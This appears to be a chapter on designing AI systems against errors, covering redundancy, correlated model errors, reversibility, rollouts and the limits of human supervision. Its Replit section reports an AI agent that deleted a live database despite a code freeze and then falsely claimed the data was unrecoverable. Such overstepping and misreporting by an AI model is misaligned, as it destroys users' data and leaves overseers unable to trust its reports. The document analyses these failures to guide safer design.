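By late 2026 the best score was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives that score to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 46 to Claude Fable 5.1. The published scores imply that Carbon answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, while Fable answered 68 percent correctly and 22 percent wrongly. Fable therefore gives 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for brainstorming but not for choosing a drug dose.

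A model with more knowledge isn't necessarily more cautious. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5. But of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 72.6 percent, up from 63.6 percent for Fable 5. The two changes cancelled out in the index.

### Three systems and a vote

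A system that can't judge its own answers may still benefit from comparison with others. *Redundancy* means using several components for one job so that one can fail without the whole failing. Suppose three systems each give a wrong answer 5 percent of the time, independently, to a yes-or-no question. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

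or about 0.7 percent. Now suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points are errors that all three make together, for instance because their training data lacked the same kind of case. This is a *common-cause failure*. The majority is always wrong in those 2 percent of cases and occasionally wrong in the rest, so its error rate is about 2.3 percent. Adding more systems with the same weakness can't bring it below 2 percent.

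Common causes of error weaken a stricter safeguard even more. Suppose the three systems act only when they all agree and otherwise call a person. Errors then get through in about one case in 8,000 if they are independent, but in one case in 50 with the shared errors.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, published in 1986, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program then ran on a million test cases. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. That was far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Professional programmers might have made fewer errors than the students,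 but they would probably have found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Language models from different companies share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
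| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. The comparison with random answers somewhat exaggerates the problem, because people would also tend to pick the more tempting wrong options, but the reason models agree doesn't affect the result of a vote.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade one another. A model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it gave less accurate models scores that were too high. When developers use one language model to check another, some errors will probably pass for the same reason.

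*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly compared with 90.5 percent. One reason is that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Another is that weaker models could outvote the best one. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which model that was.

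### A million steps without an error

Voting works far better against errors that occur at random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would have almost no chance of finishing without an error.

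Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh copy of a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each copy sees only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the right move has probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong move, the right one wins with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

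The table shows what this means for a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time, if its errors are independent.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three votes, and MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

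The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model was confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Discarding them mattered mainly because the model tended to get confused on the same moves repeatedly, and voting can't remove errors that recur in this way. Even with this filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

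The task suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were small and similar, and a short description contained everything the model needed. Each step had exactly one right answer, so the software could count votes by matching identical answers. The researchers also knew all the right answers in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate and choose *k* before the full run. Most importantly, the errors were nearly independent. When the researchers ran the same 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times.

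Few office tasks are like this. Someone planning a conference doesn't have a list of a million small steps, and two good plans may have hardly a word in common. If the model misunderstands a step, voting makes things worse. When the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one only 23 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle and that no one yet knows which important tasks can be divided so finely. Their result shows that a long task can succeed despite a high rate of random slips, but their method does little to correct the shared misconceptions found in the legal test.

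### Checking with different evidence

Redundancy is more useful when the components rely on different evidence. A second camera helps a train if the first one breaks, but fog obscures the view of both. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests combining cameras with radar, lidar, a thermal camera and maps. It also describes the *doer-checker* pattern, in which one component acts and another monitors the effect. If a learned model controls a train's speed, a checker can use a motion sensor to detect that the train is leaning too far in a curve and apply the brakes. The checker doesn't have to calculate the right speed, so it can be much simpler than the model and is unlikely to make the same errors.

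A program that calculates doses can refuse anything above a fixed maximum, and a coding agent's work can go through automatic tests before anyone uses it. These checks are simple to add and stop some of the worst errors, but they miss errors within the permitted range, such as a plausible dose for the wrong patient. Repeating a calculation on another chip works well against random hardware faults.

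### The Replit database

If an error gets past every check, the harm depends on what the system can do. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. The agent still ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked.

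The most important missing safeguard was a limit on the agent's permissions. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still delete live data. Engineers normally give a program only the access its task requires, so an agent writing code would work on a copy of the database and could not reach the original. With that separation, the same mistaken command would have destroyed only test data. The software also did not require a person's approval before an action as drastic as deletion.

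Replit had a backup, which limited the harm from the deletion to an inconvenience. But the agent's statement about the backup was wrong, and a less persistent user might have believed it and started again from nothing. Operators should therefore test their backups, keep a copy where the agent can't delete it, and not rely on an agent's account of its own mistakes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything.

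A hypothetical example shows why the test matters. Suppose an agent destroys a database in one of every 10,000 tasks, and each loss is $500,000. The average loss is then $50 per task. If restoring a backup costs $2,000 and works 95 percent of the time, the average falls to about $2.70, of which $2.50 comes from failed restorations. Making restoration more reliable would save far more than making it cheaper.

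Designers can make many other actions reversible. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a shop that automatically sends customers clothes and pays for returns. An email program can wait 30 seconds before sending a message, and an accounting agent can prepare payments that leave the bank only in the evening. These delays give somebody time to notice errors, though they don't reduce the number of errors.

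Failures also do less harm if they can't spread, so aircraft designers keep the entertainment system separate from the flight controls. The same chapter describes a US Navy ship where someone's data entry led to a division by zero, which brought down a central control component and required a three-hour restart.

### Releasing changes gradually

Companies can limit the harm from a faulty update by giving it to a few users first. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a new version does serious harm in one request out of 10,000. The new version would harm about 100 people a day if it handled every request, but only about one a day if it handled 1 percent of them. By the rule of three, the company would need to run this 1 percent trial for about three days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

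The full release would reveal the fault sooner, within about an hour, but the trial would do less harm while people react. If engineers take six hours to recognise the fault and undo the change, the full release harms another 25 people in that time, while the trial probably harms nobody else.

This requires *monitoring* to detect problems and *rollback* to return quickly to the previous version. Monitoring has to cover the harm that matters. A company that watches only for crashes won't notice an agent that books flights on the wrong day. Rollback restores the software but doesn't undo what it has already done, so travellers would still have the wrong tickets. A trial can also miss a fault that becomes serious later, as happened with Anthropic's routing bug.

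### When stopping is dangerous

Many machines have a *safe state*, a condition they enter when they can't continue safely. A lift stops, and a car parks. The designer has to choose what happens if a component returns no output. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train door, which should stay open if the software that reads its pressure sensor crashes, because a closing door could trap someone. A system can also continue with reduced performance. A train whose lidar fails might run on its cameras alone, at a lower speed and a greater distance from anything ahead.

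However, a state that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software did after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

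Stopping can also harm people outside the system, as when Waymo's waiting taxis added to the congestion during San Francisco's blackout. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a hospital may be unable to switch off a program that controls a patient's breathing until someone connects a replacement. Handing control back to the user can also be risky. Google PAIR gives the example of a navigation app that stops giving directions to a driver in an unfamiliar place during rush hour.

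Chow's rule covers these cases if *D* includes the harm from stopping. Suppose a fault in a car's sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash before the next exit. If stopping in a motorway lane has a 1 in 100 chance of causing one, the car should slow down and continue to the exit. On a quiet street, where stopping is almost harmless, the threshold should be lower, and the same fault would justify stopping at once.

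### Which measures are worth their cost?

Some safeguards are worthwhile even when the stakes are low, because they take little effort after setup. These include an undo button, restricted permissions, tested backups, fixed limits on outputs, and gradual release with rollback. They also protect against the rare case in which a seemingly harmless product does serious damage. A playlist generator, for example, works just as well without permission to delete a user's files.

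Measures that add work to every decision need higher stakes to justify them. The shop's recommender in the earlier example caused $900 of harm per million suggestions. A second model that checked each suggestion for a tenth of a cent would cost $1,000, more than all the harm it could prevent. The cancer-screening tool caused $1,000 of harm per scan on average, so a second reader who charged $50 per scan and caught half of the missed cancers would prevent $500 of harm for each $50 spent.

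The same comparison applies to single actions within one product. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and five of them are irreversible, its owner can review those five carefully and let the rest proceed. Reviewing all 1,000 would take most of the day, and after a few hundred routine requests the owner would probably start approving them without reading.

Duplicate sensors, separate computers and round-the-clock staff are worth paying for mainly where an error can kill or cause enormous losses, and even there only if the extra component fails for different reasons from the first. For example, three diagnostic models trained on the same scans may give a hospital less protection than a single model and a blood test.

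## Do human supervisors catch the errors that machines make?

Many safeguards rely on a person, such as a pharmacist who checks a dose or a driver who takes over from the software. A supervisor can approve each output before it takes effect, as a doctor does when signing a prescription that software has drafted. A supervisor can also watch the machine at work and step in, or review its decisions afterwards, as an auditor does with a sample of last month's benefit claims. These jobs have different requirements:

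| | Approving each output | Watching and stepping in | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to examine the case | A warning well before the harm | Before the harm becomes permanent |
| Information | The evidence behind the output | A live view of the machine and its surroundings | Complete records, not only complaints |
| Skill | Ability to do the task unaided | Practice in taking over | Ability to recognise an error and trace its cause |
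| Authority | Freedom to refuse | Working controls | Power to reverse decisions and stop the system |

If one requirement is missing, the others may be useless. The operator of the Las Vegas shuttle bus could not sound the horn because company policy kept the controller locked away. An employee who has to approve 2,000 insurance claims in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is enough to read the software's recommendation but not the claim.

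### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a program is right 99 times out of 100, checking it is nearly always wasted effort, so a busy person will do less of it, and not necessarily out of laziness.

Attention also fades over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. People missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the person reading it moves on.

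But people also miss rare things in images they can study for as long as they like. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that when 1 percent of cases had cancer, readers of mammograms missed cancers that they found when the rate was 50 percent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent, and that professionals are affected much as novices are. The main reason is that people demand more evidence before they report a target.

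If the same happens with machine errors, reviewers will miss a larger share of them as machines become more reliable. Suppose a program gets 10,000 of 100,000 forms wrong and a reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors, so 1,000 get through. A better version gets only 1,000 forms wrong, but the reviewer now misses 40 percent of the errors, so 400 get through. That is fewer than before, but a company that assumed its reviewer would still catch 90 percent would expect only 100.

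A better AI system can make the overall result worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI were less careful in evaluating CVs and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

### Wrong advice for doctors

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

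| Radiologists' experience | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI system was fictitious, and a real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust. The correct ratings may also have helped the radiologists somewhat, so the gap between the columns doesn't show how much worse they did with incorrect ones than they would have done alone.

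AI training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

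The average diagnostic score was 84.9 percent with the original suggestions and 73.3 percent with the altered ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the alterations lowered scores only on the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the decline may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

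Experience in the task itself may protect people better. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports with AI estimates of cancer risk, half of them deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. Advanced residents scored 90.7 and 89.3 percent. However, each group had only ten residents, and every wrong estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

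Doctors can also be too sceptical of AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct judgement in 85.6 percent of the cases in which the AI's advice was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they followed its advice only 10 percent of the time.

AI can also reduce errors overall even when automation bias causes some. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists examine 115 tissue slides with and without AI. In 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, the pathologists missed the cancer about 54 times without AI and 35 times with it. In five readings, a pathologist who had found the cancer without AI missed it when the AI's output was wrong. The AI therefore seems to have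 prevented many more misses than it caused.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

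| People and AI together, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 |

Adding AI usually improved people's results, but adding a person to an AI that was better than the person alone usually made the result worse. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. In one experiment they cite, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

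A supervisor can do damage by changing right answers. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the proportion of errors the supervisor corrects, and *w* the proportion of right answers the supervisor spoils. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. A supervisor who corrects 60 of them but wrongly changes 1 percent of the 9,900 correct decisions adds 99 new errors, so the total rises from 100 to 139. Supervision may still be worthwhile if the machine's errors are more harmful. If each does ten times as much harm as one of the supervisor's, total harm falls by about half. The meta-analysis measured average performance, so it can't show whether supervisors prevent the worst errors.

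Newer studies of generative AI, such as chatbots, show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

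*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers. In those conditions, the human and AI together did about as well as the better of the two alone, or slightly better. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so this is weak evidence that feedback caused the improvement. Feedback is also slow in many jobs. For example, a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for two years.

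### The remote helper and the school bus

A human supervisor can turn a machine's correct action into an error. In January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB, the federal agency investigating the case, the employee replied "No", although the bus's stop arms were extended. The taxi then passed the bus, but there was no crash.

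The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account in March. The employee may have had a poor view despite the daylight and clear weather, misread the scene, or answered in haste. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, which may have made the road look open.

A wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" only makes the taxi wait a little longer. A safer design would therefore require more evidence for "no", for example by asking a second employee or keeping the taxi stopped while its cameras can see an extended stop arm.

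### Voice recognition and the English tests

In February 2014, a BBC documentary showed organised cheating in an English test that the British government accepted for visas. Some candidates had paid for proxies to take the speaking test. The test's provider, Educational Testing Service, used voice recognition to look for the same voice under several names. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 58,464 tests, or 88 percent of those taken since 2011.

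Two trained listeners then checked each match independently. They confirmed 58 percent and rejected the rest, so they did more than approve the software's results. ETS classified 33,663 British tests as invalid, and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, began cancelling visas. By February 2017 it had cancelled or shortened visas, or decided to remove people, in more than 35,000 cases linked to the test.

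Nobody knew how often the listeners were wrong. ETS had not used voice recognition on this test before and ran no pilot or control group. The 19 staff experienced in such checks could not handle the workload, so ETS brought in about 70 others, who attended a training event and worked with an experienced colleague. The Home Office sent five officials, none of them experts in the technology, to see the process, and did not seek an independent expert assessment for two years.

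An expert working for the National Union of Students then wrote that human checks of this kind could be wrong up to 30 percent of the time. The Home Office's expert put the proportion of people wrongly identified at well under 1 percent. He started from the software's 2 percent error rate in a trial on a similar test and reasoned that the listeners had caught most of those errors. But either the software was wrong much more often than in the trial, or the listeners gave thousands of cheats the benefit of the doubt. Neither expert had data on the listeners' accuracy.

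ETS could have measured it by mixing in pairs of recordings known to come from different people. Two listeners also give less protection than they seem to if both hear the same poor recording, because they may make the same errors.

Review came too late for many people. At least 11,000 people who had taken the test left the country. About 2,500 of them were forced to leave, and some of the others may have left for unrelated reasons. Some people could appeal only from abroad, and the courts ruled in 2017 that this did not sufficiently protect their rights. People with invalid or questionable results won more than 3,600 appeals, but often on grounds such as family life. In the first 385 appeals the Home Office lost, 17 percent of the people proved that they had not cheated. The National Audit Office concluded that cheating was widespread but that nobody could reliably estimate how many innocent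 people were affected by the response.

### Where human checks work

Supervisors catch errors best when they can test an answer instead of judging whether it looks right. A programmer can run a piece of code, and an accountant can add up the figures again. If the code crashes, a persuasive explanation from the AI makes no difference. But tests find only the errors they cover. The Claude Code bug of 2026 passed both human review and automated tests.

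A second reader can also catch an AI's errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI as when it was a person. This is some evidence that automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, is not universal. But the AI raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was still lower when it read first, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent. The paper also cites ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which screening found about as many cancers when an AI replaced one of two radiologists. Disagreements that needed a further decision rose by 38 percent, which offset some of the work saved.

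Selective referral gives people more time for doubtful cases, as in the Swedish screening trial, where only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. It also makes errors more common among the cases they review. Suppose 10,000 scans contain 50 cancers, and software refers the 1,000 riskiest scans, which contain 40 of them. The cancer rate is 0.5 percent overall, but 4 percent in the referred scans and about 0.1 percent in the other 9,000. Checking those 9,000 is even harder than checking the full set, so it is unlikely to find many of the ten remaining cancers.

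### Which remedies help?

Displaying an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. In the pathology study, the cancers that both the AI and the pathologists missed all had low confidence scores, but the less experienced pathologists ignored the scores. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing confidence or explanations. A more conspicuous warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians. Three of the six ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors. One group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each suggestion, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights would help less with errors that all the models share.

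Another remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw a computer's marks on a mammogram immediately with people who searched the image before seeing the marks. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. But the person then has to do the whole task, so the AI saves little or no time.

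Supervisors can also practise on known errors. Airports project pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, tell the screener afterwards that the weapon wasn't real, and retrain screeners who miss too many. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added extra images that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, without raising more false alarms.

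The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones. Practice on doses ten times too high may therefore do little to help a pharmacist notice a normal dose for the wrong patient. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting known cases did not improve cancer detection beyond what two readers achieved. Inserted errors can still be used to measure how many errors a supervisor catches.

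### When does a supervisor count as a safeguard?

Human supervisors should count as a safeguard only if there is evidence that they catch the errors that matter, at the normal workload and in time to prevent harm. Laws such as the EU's AI Act can require that people be able to stop a system, but this doesn't mean they will notice when they should stop it.

An operator could get this evidence by inserting 100 realistic errors into a few months of ordinary work and removing any that the supervisor approves before they affect anyone. If the supervisor catches 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. If the risk assessment assumed 95 percent, the supervisor is missing about eight times as many errors as expected. The operator should also count how many correct answers the supervisor changes, and repeat the test whenever the machine improves or the workload grows.

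British safety guidance assumes a human failure rate of one in ten, but that figure is for operators responding to an alarm, and a plausible wrong diagnosis doesn't set one off. The figure therefore can't replace a test of how many errors a supervisor catches. If nobody has measured this, a developer of a high-stakes system should calculate its expected harm as if nobody were checking.
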